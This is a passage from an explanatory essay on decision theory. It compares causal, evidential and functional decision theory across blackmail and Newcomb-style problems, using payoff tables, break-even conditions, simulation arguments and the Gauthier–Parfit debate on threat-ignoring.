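The system adopts the second rule. If it then finds that the virus is out, it applies the rule and refuses.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent gives up nothing by choosing between policies. "Do whatever looks best after each observation" is itself a policy, so such an agent can adopt it whenever it is the best one, whereas an agent that always decides afresh can't follow a policy that its later reasoning would overturn. Soares and Fallenstein judge each policy by its prospects before the observation. Whether that is still the right measure for someone who has already received the demand is a separate dispute.

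They admit that it may seem strange for an agent to set aside what it can plainly see. They suggest thinking of the system as acting as if it couldn't tell whether it was really looking at the virus or existed only in the researcher's imagination, as the researcher worked out what it would do. They trace the idea of choosing global policies to the philosopher David Gauthier, who defended it in 1994, and to Wei Dai, who made it part of his updateless decision theory in 2009.

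### The formulas side by side

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT as two versions of one instruction, to choose the act with the highest expected value:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E( V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x )

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E( V | do( FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a ) )

The symbols have these meanings:

- **P** is the set of probabilities the agent gives to the ways the world might be.
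- **G** is a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever depends on it. For CDT, the arrows stand for causes. For FDT, there are also arrows from the output of the agent's decision procedure to anything that computes or predicts that output.
- **x** is what the agent has observed, such as the arrival of a demand.
- **A** is the set of available acts, and **a** is one of them. Here the acts are paying and refusing.
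- **V** is the value of the outcome in dollars, and **E(V | …)** is its expected value on the supposition written after the bar.
- **argmax** picks out the act for which that expected value is highest.
- **ACT** and **OBS** are the variables for the agent's physical act and for what she observes.
- **do(…)** is an operator from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets a variable to a chosen value, updates everything the arrows lead to from there, and leaves the rest alone.
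- **FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲)** is the variable for the output of the agent's own decision procedure, given those beliefs and that observation. The underlining marks it as a name in her model, so that she can reason about the output before she knows what it is.

The formula for EDT is the CDT formula with "ACT = a" in place of "do(ACT = a)".

A CDT agent chooses as if she were setting her act, which has no influence on the blackmailer's forecast, whereas an FDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure, which influences both her act and the forecast.

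CDT and FDT also treat the observation differently. The CDT formula conditions on "OBS = x", so every possibility the agent considers includes the demand she has received. The FDT formula has no such condition, and the observation instead determines which variable the agent sets. One variable stands for her procedure's output when a demand arrives, and another for its output when none does. A victim who has received a demand sets the first variable and can consider possibilities in which the demand never came.

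In the mechanical case, she first sets the output to "pay". The chance that the program is running is then about 1, and she loses $1,000. She then sets the output to "refuse". If the program ran now, it would cost her $1,000,000, but the chance that it runs is about 0, so her expected loss is also about 0 and she refuses. This formula still compares acts, not policies, though Yudkowsky and Soares believe the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. The formula also needs a diagram that already has the right arrows, and how an agent could know which arrows are right is a separate question.

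### The break-even condition

Real predictors make mistakes, and a person who would refuse sometimes receives a demand anyway. Whether the policy is still worth having depends on five quantities:

- *D*, the size of the demand
- *H*, the harm that the threatener will do if the victim refuses
- *r*, the chance that someone who would pay receives a threat
- *q*, the chance that someone who would refuse receives one
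- *c*, the chance that the threatener carries out a threat after a refusal

If payment always averts the harm, a payer loses *D* whenever a threat arrives, which is *r* × *D* on average. A refuser loses *H* only if a threat arrives and the threatener then carries it out, which comes to *q* × *c* × *H*. Refusing is therefore the better policy when

*q* × *c* × *H* < *r* × *D*

If payment does not always avert the harm, or if the blackmailer comes back for more, payers lose more than *r* × *D* and refusal becomes more attractive.

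When threateners pay no attention to whom they threaten, *q* equals *r*, and the condition reduces to *c* × *H* < *D*. This is the comparison a CDT victim makes after the demand has arrived. So if the expected harm is greater than the demand, refusing does better only if *q* is smaller than *r* by a large enough factor.

In the mechanical case, *r* and *c* are both 1, the demand is $1,000 and the harm is $1,000,000, so refusing is better as long as *q* is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay. A refuser then loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses, even after she has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

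They go on to say that she would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%. This appears to be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110 on average and would be better still. They presumably meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100. (The revised version of May 2018 has the smaller figure.)

The table compares three cases in which threateners always carry out their threats when refused. The fourth column assumes that every payer receives a demand. The last column assumes instead that the predictor is equally accurate about payers and refusers, so his accuracy must be above *H* / (*H* + *D*) for refusal to do better.

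| | Demand | Harm | Refusing is better if *q* is below | Refusing is better if accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| The private letters | $10,000 | $100,000 | 10% | 90.9% |
| Counterfactual blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 66.7% | 60% |

A policy of refusal therefore works best against threateners who demand a lot relative to the harm they threaten. If the demand is nearly as large as the harm, refusing is better than paying even when the predictor is mediocre. If the demand is tiny compared with the harm, one wrong prediction can hurt a refuser more than a lifetime of payments would have. Schwarz's example, in which paying a single dollar averts ruin, is an extreme case. If ruin costs $1,000,000, paying is the better policy once the blackmailer threatens more than one refuser in a million.

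The hitchhiker's problem may have the same structure as mechanical blackmail, and it involves the same two sums, $1,000 and $1,000,000, but refusing the blackmailer takes a far more accurate predictor to justify than paying the driver. Paying is the better policy even if the driver's accuracy is only slightly above 50%, because a traveller who would keep her money dies when he reads her correctly. A blackmail victim who would refuse loses $1,000,000 when the blackmailer reads her incorrectly, so she needs him to be right almost every time.

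An agent who follows the condition doesn't always refuse. If the blackmailer errs with 0.09% of refusers, refusing would cost her $900 on average, so he can't get $1,000 from her but could get $800. In general, a threatener can gain up to *q* × *c* × *H* from his mistakes, provided that he can commit himself to asking for no more than that.

### Threateners who threaten everyone

Some threateners don't try to predict who will pay. They send the same demand to every address they have, so a refuser is as likely to receive it as a payer.

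Suppose that each person faces exactly one potential blackmailer. With probability *u* he threatens everyone, and otherwise he threatens only those he correctly predicts will pay. Payers then always receive a demand, while refusers receive one with probability *u*. If both kinds of blackmailer carry out their threats, refusing is better only when *u* is below *D* / *H*. That threshold is 10% for the private letters and 0.1% with the figures from mechanical blackmail, where one indiscriminate blackmailer in a thousand is enough to cancel the advantage of refusing.

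Mistakes and indiscriminate threats add up. If the careful blackmailers wrongly threaten a share *e* of refusers, then

*q* = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *e*

In the example where *e* is 0.09%, refusing was only slightly better than paying, so just over one indiscriminate blackmailer in 10,000 is enough to make paying better.

But people who threaten everyone may be less likely to carry out their threats, since publishing takes effort and risks arrest each time. Suppose that 20% of the blackmailers with private letters are indiscriminate. If they always publish after a refusal, a refuser loses $20,000 on average and a payer loses $10,000, so paying is better. If they publish only a quarter of the time, the refuser's average loss falls to $5,000 and refusing is better. A target loses nothing by refusing someone who sends out a million demands and has no letters.

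A victim who can tell which blackmailers chose her because they expected her to pay, and which ones threaten people indiscriminately, can refuse the first kind and pay the second if the harm they are likely to do exceeds the demand. But this rule gives a careful blackmailer a reason to disguise his letter as a mass mailing, so she can follow it safely only if the disguise would fail.

One victim's policy has no effect on an indiscriminate blackmailer, but a whole town refusing to pay would put him out of business. If he has bound himself to publish, then at the costs assumed earlier he loses money unless more than 40% of his victims pay. An agent who decides by the break-even condition alone ignores this collective effect, unless she thinks her neighbours reason as she does.

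### A threatener who has already read the code

An agent that follows CDT and foresees blackmail could try to defend itself by becoming an agent that refuses. A computer program might do this by rewriting its own code. Soares and Fallenstein show that this defence fails if the threatener got the information for his prediction before the agent could change.

A program that follows causal decision theory (CDT) can choose differently depending on when it is asked, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Suppose a CDT program will shortly be copied and made to play against the copy. Before the copying, it would rewrite itself to cooperate,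 because the copy would inherit the change and both would get 2. After the copying, neither program would make that change, even though its preferences are the same, because it could not cause the other to change too.

In retro blackmail, the researcher with the virus has a copy of the trading system's original source code. The system knows this. It has an opportunity to install a patch that would bind it to refuse, after he has taken the code but before he decides whether to release the virus. He uses the original code to predict whether the system will install the patch, and so whether it will pay. A CDT system compares its options as follows:

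| What the researcher concludes from the old code | System installs the patch | System does not install it |
|---|---|---|
| The system will install the patch | No virus, no loss | No virus, no loss |
| The system will not install it | Virus, refusal, loss of $150 million | Virus, payment, loss of $100 million |

The system reasons that its choice doesn't affect which row it is in, since it can't change what is written in a stolen copy. Without the patch, it does as well as with it in the upper row and $50 million better in the lower one. It therefore declines the patch, the researcher predicts this, and the system loses $100 million. Its reasoning is the dominance argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, applied to a decision about one's own character.

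The system might even pay to stop someone from installing the patch. If it is certain that the researcher will conclude that it has no patch, then the patch would cost it $50 million, and it would pay up to about $49 million to avoid it. Soares and Fallenstein note that the amount depends on how probable the system thinks this conclusion is. If the probability were one half, the patch would cost it $25 million on average. In the worst case, the system would pay $49 million to avoid the patch and then $100 million to the researcher, for a total loss of $149 million, almost as much as if the virus had gone off. A system that was disposed to install the patch would lose nothing.

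Choosing policies is not enough to solve this problem. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an updateless version of CDT refuses in counterfactual blackmail but still pays in retro blackmail, because its choice of policy has no causal effect on the code that the researcher already has. They think the system also has to recognise that the researcher, when he works through the old code, is running the same reasoning it is running now. Recognising this is the step from causal to subjunctive dependence. If the shared reasoning ends in "install the patch", it ends that way in both places, and the researcher does not release his virus.

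They make one version of this reasoning precise as a procedure that searches for mathematical proofs. For simplicity, they leave out the patch and let the system choose directly between paying and refusing. The system's possible results, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The procedure starts with the best result, 0, and looks for a proof that paying leads to it. There is none, since a system that pays gets blackmailed. It then looks for a proof that refusing leads to 0 and finds one, because the researcher's copy would also refuse and he would not release the virus. The procedure then stops and returns "refuse".

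Soares and Fallenstein offer this as a definition of the best choice, not as a procedure anyone could run. It requires a way to tell whether a proof exists, which no computer can do in general, and it doesn't help when results are only probable. Another problem is that if one can prove that a program will refuse, then any statement of the form "if it pays, then …" is trivially true, including "if it pays, it loses nothing". They conclude that nobody yet has a satisfactory account of what would happen if a program gave a different output from the one it actually gives.

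### A letter that only brings news

Refusal is also the better policy in a case where the sender cannot harm anyone. This case, too, comes from Soares and Fallenstein, whose version involves a stock-market scandal. Later papers use termites instead and call it XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of two". A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor finds out whether this is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. The letter explains all this.

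| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| No termites | Letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

An EDT agent who receives the letter compares the two cells in which a letter arrives. If she pays, she can be certain that the house is sound and she has lost only $1,000, whereas if she refuses, she can be certain that it has termites. Paying is much better news, so she pays. But neither the letter nor her answer affects the house. Someone choosing a policy compares the columns instead, and finds that refusing does as well as paying if there are termites and $1,000 better if there are none.

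In the original version, the trading system estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the researcher asks for $100 million. A system that refuses loses $0.6 million on average, all from the scandal. One that pays has the same average loss from the scandal but also pays $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without one, which brings its average loss to $100.2 million.

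Some defenders of EDT say that an agent with enough self-knowledge avoids such mistakes, because once she knows what she is inclined to do, her act gives her no further evidence about what caused the inclination. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that in this case she pays even if she knows herself perfectly. Her act is evidence about the termites because the sender chose when to write, not because of a hidden cause of her inclinations.

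*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) explains that CDT and FDT agents both refuse, but for different reasons. A CDT agent refuses because paying can't cause the termites to go away. An FDT agent reasons that paying might have changed whether she got the letter, but not whether she has termites, so a habit of paying would only change when letters arrive. If each agent has termites and is asked what would have happened had she paid, the CDT agent answers that she would have had the same letter and the same termites and been $1,000 poorer, which could happen only if a perfect predictor had made a mistake. The FDT agent answers that no letter would have come.

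XOR blackmail is therefore not a threat in the ordinary sense, since the sender will do nothing to the house whatever she answers. It still separates the theories, because an EDT agent pays both this sender and the mechanical blackmailer, a CDT agent pays only the blackmailer, and an FDT agent pays neither. It also shows that FDT is more than a rule for making one's observations pleasant, since an FDT agent who refuses will receive a letter only when her house has termites, and she accepts this because the letters do her no harm.

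### Commitment without a price

The victims in the previous section gained by restricting their own choices, but every method they used had a drawback. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) describes functional decision theory (FDT) as a way to get the same benefit without one. An FDT agent facing an accurate predictor treats her reasoning as if it were already a public promise, and does what she would have wanted to commit to. Topper regards this as a matter of degree, since the commitment works only as well as the predictor can detect it.

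To compare the theories, Topper ran computer simulations in which agents that earned more left more copies of themselves. In each generation, 1% of the population reproduced and 1% died, with the chances depending on earnings, and 0.1% changed type at random. In one experiment, 10,000 agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs after receiving a signal about their opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. A third followed FDT, a third always cooperated, and a third always defected, as CDT agents would. The FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. In the first generation they could expect to earn 6.8 points a game, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators, and they later took over the population.

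The result depended on how accurate the agents' signals about each other were. When the signals were right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents never found it worth cooperating and did no better than the defectors. They began to win at about 65%. They could also take over a population that started with a large majority of defectors, although this took longer and didn't happen when Topper switched off the random changes of type.

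Topper also had agents play the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which he treats as equivalent to the hitchhiker's problem. With a predictor who was right 99% of the time and prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, FDT agents spread so fast that they reached the same share of the population even when the population started with none. When he drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly took over in three of six runs, and in all three the predictor was right at least 68.9% of the time.

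These simulations reward each type of agent for its average earnings over many games, and a policy of leaving the $1,000 was always going to win by that standard. Lewis could have accepted every result, since he never denied that one-boxers end up richer. The results do show that fairly modest predictive ability can be enough for FDT agents to prosper.

None of Topper's three games involves blackmail, and the accuracy that was high enough in them may be too low to make refusal the better policy against a threat. If a blackmailer predicted both payers and refusers correctly 65% of the time, refusal would be better in the virus case, where the threshold is 60%. It would not be better in the case of the private letters, which requires 90.9% accuracy, or in mechanical blackmail, which requires 99.9%.

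## How could an agent know that a threat depends on its own policy?

Refusal is the better policy only if people who would refuse receive far fewer threats than people who would pay. But records of past threats can show this difference even when refusing doesn't prevent any threats.

Suppose a blackmailer holds damaging letters about 1,000 doctors and 1,000 teachers. He knows only that 95% of the doctors would pay him and 5% of the teachers would, so he sends his demand to every doctor and no teacher. He asks for $10,000 and always does $100,000 of harm when refused. Of the 1,000 people who would pay, 950 receive a demand, compared with 50 of the 1,000 who would refuse. Refusers therefore lose $5,000 on average and payers lose $9,500, but nobody would gain by switching from paying to refusing, because the blackmailer chooses his targets by profession. A doctor receives the demand whatever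 she would do, and then loses $100,000 by refusing or $10,000 by paying, while a teacher never receives it.

The argument for refusal therefore works only if the threatener's choice varies with the victim's policy. It clearly does if he predicts her perfectly and acts on his prediction. Macé suggests treating such a predictor as a second player who observes the agent's choice and makes his best response to it. The victim then in effect moves first, and does best by refusing. A correspondent quoted in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) goes further, suggesting that causal decision theorists reason correctly but fail to formalise problems that contain very good predictors. He thinks standard causal methods give the right answer once the game is written down properly. But writing it down properly requires knowing how the threatener makes his forecast.

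### Groups, records and simulations

The town's blackmailer guesses from group membership. The philosopher William MacAskill gives a similar version of Newcomb's problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor looks only at nationality. The predictor isn't running anything like the chooser's decision procedure, so on the most natural reading an FDT agent treats his forecast as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT agents would take both boxes in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate their theory. By the same reasoning, an FDT doctor pays the blackmailer unless she thinks many other doctors reason as she does and he will notice when they stop paying.

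Other threateners judge character from a track record. If the victim began refusing demands years ago, her record has already made today's demand less likely. If she first decides to refuse today, she is too late to influence a blackmailer who has already read her record. Her refusal can only deter later threateners who hear about it, which is the argument from reputation that causal decision theorists accept. An FDT agent might claim a closer link between today's decision and her record, because her earlier refusals came from the procedure she is using now. This claim is plausible if the earlier demands closely resembled today's. But someone can refuse small demands for years and then secretly pay a large one, and a threatener couldn't tell this from her record of refusing the small ones.

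A threatener who simulates the victim, or who reads her source code like the researcher in retro blackmail, can respond to the decision she is about to make. If her reasoning about the demand leads her to refuse, his copy of that reasoning also ends in refusal. One could test whether threats depend on an agent's policy by changing the policy at random and checking whether the threats change with it. A programmer could do this with many copies of a program, but a human victim usually knows only what the blackmailer tells her about how he chose her.

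### Two analyses from 2026

Sjölander builds a version of this test into a causal model of Newcomb's problem, with an arrow from a variable for the agent's decision theory to the prediction. A predictor might use facts that can influence which theory the agent follows, such as her age, sex or education, or facts that her theory can influence, such as her eye movements, body language or neural activity. If a teacher persuaded her to follow a different theory, her age would stay the same but her body language might change, so the prediction could change only if the predictor used facts of the second kind.

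Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing prediction would rise if someone made the whole population follow CDT instead of EDT. Sjölander assumes that the agents have correct beliefs and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box. CDT agents then earn more on average if

Δ < *x* / *z*

where *x* is the small prize and *z* the large one. With the usual prizes, this is the same tenth of a percentage point as before, but it now applies to the effect of changing people's theory, not to a difference between people who already take one box or two. The threshold for the private letters needs the same reading: what counts is how often people would receive a demand after someone had taught them to refuse.

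Sjölander's measure suits a legislator or teacher deciding which theory to promote. It doesn't determine what someone should do once the boxes are in front of her, and a CDT agent in his model takes both boxes even when Δ is 1.

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, wants to describe predictors who could actually exist. He points out that a participant who knows too much about the predictor's method no longer faces Newcomb's problem. In a story he takes from earlier authors, an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. To restore the problem, Neal supposes that she has just begun her studies after a career in military intelligence and doesn't know what her fellow students think.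 Even then, she must regard herself as typical of them, or the oracle's success with other students gives her little evidence about her own case.

Neal argues that when the predictor works from categories like this, taking both boxes is rational. He thinks nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulated person would also be conscious and couldn't tell that she wasn't the real one. A CDT agent then takes one box, because her choice may be the one that causes the predictor to put in the million.

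The same reasoning gives a less definite answer for blackmail. Suppose the blackmailer simulates the victim reading his demand and sends it only if the simulated victim pays. Suppose also that both the simulated and the real victim care about the real one's losses.

- If she expects both versions to pay, she may think it equally likely that she is the real or the simulated one. Refusing would save $10,000 if she is simulated and cost an extra $90,000 if she is real, so she pays.
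- If she expects both versions to refuse, she can infer that she is the simulated one, because the real one would never receive a demand. If she paid, the blackmailer would send a real demand, and the real victim would refuse it and lose $100,000. So she refuses.

Either expectation is self-confirming, and causal reasoning alone doesn't determine which one she should have. Someone choosing a policy for both versions would choose refusal, because it has no downside when the simulation is accurate.

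The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, rejects the premise. He argues that he knows he is conscious, and we can stipulate that the simulation isn't, so he knows he is not the simulation. A reader replied that if he can notice such a difference and act on it, the simulation is a poor predictor of what he will do.

### Supposing that a function had a different output

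A victim who follows FDT faces a technical difficulty even if she knows that the blackmailer has copied her reasoning. Her decision procedure is a mathematical function. If it returns "refuse" when a demand arrives, that output is as necessary as the fact that 6288 + 1048 = 7336. To work out what would happen if she paid, she has to suppose that the function returns "pay", which is mathematically impossible. Philosophers call this a counterpossible supposition.

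Schwarz objects that "we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions", and he has three more specific worries.

The first is the problem Soares and Fallenstein met in their proof search. If a program refuses to pay, any statement about what follows if it pays is trivially true. Schwarz notes that mathematicians reason this way when they suppose there is a largest prime to derive a contradiction.

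Schwarz also worries that the agent's probabilities may be incoherent. An agent who supposes that her function returns "pay" presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which may entail that the function returns "refuse". Her probabilities would then break the rule that whatever follows from a certainty is itself certain. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an existing mathematical foundation for CDT carries over to FDT, but the foundation requires coherent probabilities.

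Finally, a function's output is not an event at a particular time and place, so it is unclear what else changes with it. For example, when the victim supposes that she pays the blackmailer, she may not be able to hold fixed that she pays the driver in Parfit's desert. If she can't, she might pay the blackmailer because of the advantages of paying the driver.

MacAskill adds that when he tries to imagine the closest world in which an arithmetic sum has a different answer, he imagines one whose laws of nature are so different that it contains no atoms and nothing of value. Imagining such a world doesn't help someone decide whether to pay $10,000.

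Schwarz asks why an agent couldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who pays". This is possible, since such agents exist. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar idea in a passage that jackmastermind quotes in *Contaminated Worlds Theory*. They reply that imagining a different function isn't enough. The agent must also imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts as if it behaved like the different one, and this brings back the original problem.

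A simpler method would be to ask what the agent would expect to happen if she *learned* that her function returns "pay". Bentham's Bulldog argues that this turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT. Suppose a predictor fills the boxes by checking for a gene that makes people take both. Learning that her function returns "take one" would be evidence that she lacks the gene, so the agent would take one box, though an FDT agent is supposed to ignore this kind of correlation. Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't help. In the smoking lesion problem, one could add an algorithm that checks for the lesion and harms those who have it, and the agent would then refrain from smoking because her choice correlates with that algorithm's output.

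One reader of Bentham's Bulldog replied that causal diagrams have a similar foundational problem, since Pearl's definition of an intervention is ultimately circular. The reply has some merit, but experimenters can often carry out an intervention and see what changes, whereas nobody can make a function return something other than its output. An experimenter can replace one agent's program with another and watch how the predictor responds. This shows the effect of changing a policy in advance, but an FDT agent still needs an argument that her present choice has the same influence.

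### Two calculators

MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which processes share an algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign machine computes the negative of each answer, and the algorithms differ. If the foreign convention is the reverse of ours, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and that people decide how to interpret them. If so, the same is true of an agent and a predictor who simulates her, and whether she should take one box depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

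Looser standards for a match cause a different problem. Some part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's procedure under some interpretation, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice.

A reader of Bentham's Bulldog proposed a practical test of whether knowing one output helps you work out the other. He imagines a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of a program, written in languages that are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. The program can assume that it cooperates and then prove that the translated copy cooperates too. MacAskill's minus signs don't prevent such a proof. But the proof requires a full description of both programs, and nobody has one for a blackmailer who relies on a hunch about his victim.

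MacAskill also objects to sudden jumps in FDT's verdicts. Suppose a lesion makes people take one box and also mechanically causes money to be put in that box. An FDT agent takes both boxes. Suppose instead that a person looks at the lesion, concludes that the agent will take one box, and puts the money in. The agent would presumably take one box, because someone is now predicting her. Some "predictors" fall between these cases because they only half understand what they are doing, and at some point a tiny change in one of them would reverse the verdict.

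Defenders of FDT reply that small changes often reverse choices when the options are close in value. An agent who compares expected values switches when one option's value rises from just below the other's to just above it, and a CDT agent can switch when she becomes slightly more confident that one thing causes another. This is a good answer if an FDT agent assigns probabilities to whether the prediction depends on her decision, but it doesn't explain what makes the prediction depend on it.

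### Pragmatic FDT

A variant proposed in 2026, pragmatic FDT, is meant to avoid both impossible suppositions and any general definition of "the same algorithm". The agent follows four steps:

1. She works out what a CDT agent would do and how well she could expect to fare. This is her default.
2. She searches for parts of the world that probably correspond to her own decision process.
3. For each one, she finds the policy that would be best if the corresponding process changed along with hers. She weights this by the probability that the correspondence is real, and assumes that otherwise the world responds only to causes.
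4. She adopts the best policy she has found if it beats the default. If none does, she acts as a CDT agent would.

Two processes *f* and *g* correspond if relabelling the inputs and outputs of *f* gives those of *g*. If φ is the relabelling, then *g*(φ(*x*)) = φ(*f*(*x*)) for every input *x* that matters. MacAskill's calculators correspond because keeping the inputs the same and reversing the signs of the outputs turns one calculator's results into the other's, so the agent needn't decide what the minus sign means. A correspondence can be partial, so two negotiators from the same culture might correspond only in how they respond to a low offer. The agent also needs a correspondence it can use, and nobody has found one between a person's brain and the American economy.

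The agent can use ordinary means to look for processes that match her own decision-making. Exact copies are easy to recognise. If she can't see inside a process, she can give it many different inputs and look for one where its output differs from hers. If someone claims to predict people's choices, she can use randomised trials to check whether his predictions depend on how people decide or only on a gene that correlates with their choices.

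The agent takes both boxes if the predictor bases his prediction on her nationality, and usually also if he relies on a shrewd hunch. She takes one box if he simulates her. If she becomes clever enough to tell when she is being simulated, she takes one box in the simulation and both in reality. The verdict does change abruptly, but at the points where a correspondence she can use appears or changes.

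Pragmatic FDT makes the dispute more concrete, but much of the dispute now depends on the probability in the third step. The victim with the private letters should refuse only if she is more than 90% sure that the correspondence exists, even if it would make the blackmailer's forecast perfect. She can't check this by running randomised trials on him, and he may lie about his methods. Agents who differ in their ability to find correspondences will choose differently, and the proposal allows for this.

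The arrival of the demand creates a further difficulty. Suppose the victim was 95% sure that the blackmailer's forecast mirrored her reasoning, with a 1% error rate, and that otherwise he threatens everyone. As a refuser, she had a 5.95% chance of receiving a demand and an expected loss of $5,950, so refusing was the better policy. If she is sure that she would refuse, receiving the demand is strong evidence that the forecast doesn't mirror her reasoning, and the probability that it does falls from 95% to about 16%. If she repeats the third step with the new figure, refusing has an expected cost of about $84,000, so she pays. A blackmailer who does mirror her reasoning would foresee this and send the demand. To keep the benefit of refusing, she has to go on using the probability she had before the demand came, but the four steps don't include this requirement.

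Under the proposal, the agent also ignores the correspondence and falls back on CDT when others try to extort her by reasoning about predictions. This is hard to reconcile with the four steps, which favour refusal in mechanical blackmail, because a CDT victim pays a committed blackmailer. The proposal's author defends refusal elsewhere, in a ransomware example, accepting the resulting losses as part of a winning policy.

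### The cost of never crediting a prediction

An agent could avoid these difficulties by always treating predictions as fixed, as a CDT agent does. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who makes money from such an agent. The seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe she is right 75% of the time.

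A box that the buyer chooses contains the $3 only if she was wrong, so on average he loses 25 cents:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

He should evidently buy neither box. But a CDT agent reasons that the boxes are already filled and that at least one contains money, whatever the seller predicted. He must therefore think that at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing money. He calculates that buying that box has an expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. Once he has chosen, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

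Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes, and he foresees that on Tuesday he will buy one and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept his money by turning down both offers.

The seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she can correctly predict which of the two boxes the buyer will choose 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the other one. A CDT buyer then expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average. People are often this predictable even when they try not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

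A causal decision theorist might reply that the buyer should toss a coin, though orthodox CDT never requires this, since a coin toss is at best as good as the better box. If the seller can see him reach for a coin, she can arrange to empty the boxes when he does, and he will then prefer to choose a box without tossing a coin. Other defenders could dismiss the case as irrelevant, accept the loss, or revise CDT so that it avoids the loss but still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

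The example shows that an agent can lose money by ignoring how predictable he is, even to a mediocre predictor, but it doesn't show that he should refuse blackmail. An EDT agent turns down both boxes because buying either would be bad news about its contents, yet she still pays the mechanical blackmailer once the demand has arrived. Declining the boxes also carries no risk, whereas a victim who refuses a committed blackmailer suffers the harm.

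## Is it rational to refuse once the threat is real?

Suppose the victim with the private letters is certain that the blackmailer's forecast depends on her policy and is accurate enough to make refusal the better policy, so she has become someone who refuses. Then he misjudges her, binds himself to publish if she refuses, and sends the demand. Refusing will now cost her $90,000 more than paying, and no other blackmailer will ever learn her answer. Does her good reason for becoming a refuser also give her good reason to refuse now?

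Gauthier thought that an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition, and that a disposition is rational if a person can expect to do best by having it. Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* describes this view as a revision of the Self-interest Theory, which usually judges each act by its expected results for the person who does it. Gauthier wanted to defend the keeping of promises. He argued that people are too "translucent" to hide their intentions reliably, so others will exclude anyone who means to break her promises whenever that would benefit her. She does better as a trustworthy person, and Gauthier concluded that it is rational for her to keep her word even when she knows that breaking it would be better for her.

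In 1984 Gauthier used similar reasoning about nuclear deterrence. A country may prevent an attack by sincerely intending to retaliate, even though retaliating after an attack would be pointless and suicidal. In *Devil's Bargains* (1984), Lewis set out the paradox that it may be right to form this intention and wrong to fulfil it. He accepted that the intention could be rational and the retaliation irrational. Gauthier denied that a rational policy can require irrational acts, so he held that a country that was right to form the intention is right to act on it. He acknowledged in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) that he had since departed from parts of this argument. The victim who refuses is in a similar position to the country that retaliates. She tried to protect herself by being ready to do something that would hurt her, the protection failed, and now she has to decide whether to do it.

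### A bomb and a coconut

Parfit first gave his counterexample in *Reasons and Persons*. Two men live on a desert island, and each can see what the other intends. One has a bomb that would kill them both. He makes himself a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats even when this is worse for him, and forces the other man to work for him by threatening to set off the bomb. The captive can't escape by killing his captor, because the bomb explodes unless the captor regularly dials a secret number. But the captive can make himself a threat-ignorer, someone who always ignores threats even when he knows this will be worse for him. His captor would see the change and stop making threats, since he would carry out any threat that was ignored and die. The captive runs a small risk and almost certainly gains his freedom.

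Then, by bad luck, the captor forgets for a moment that the captive is now disposed to ignore threats, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The captive ignores the threat, and they both die.

Parfit thought it rational for the captive to become a threat-ignorer but irrational for him to ignore this threat. He concluded that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition but irrational to act on it. Gauthier at first accepted that the captive should keep the coconut and die. He later revised his view, and Parfit responded to several versions of it, changing the story each time.

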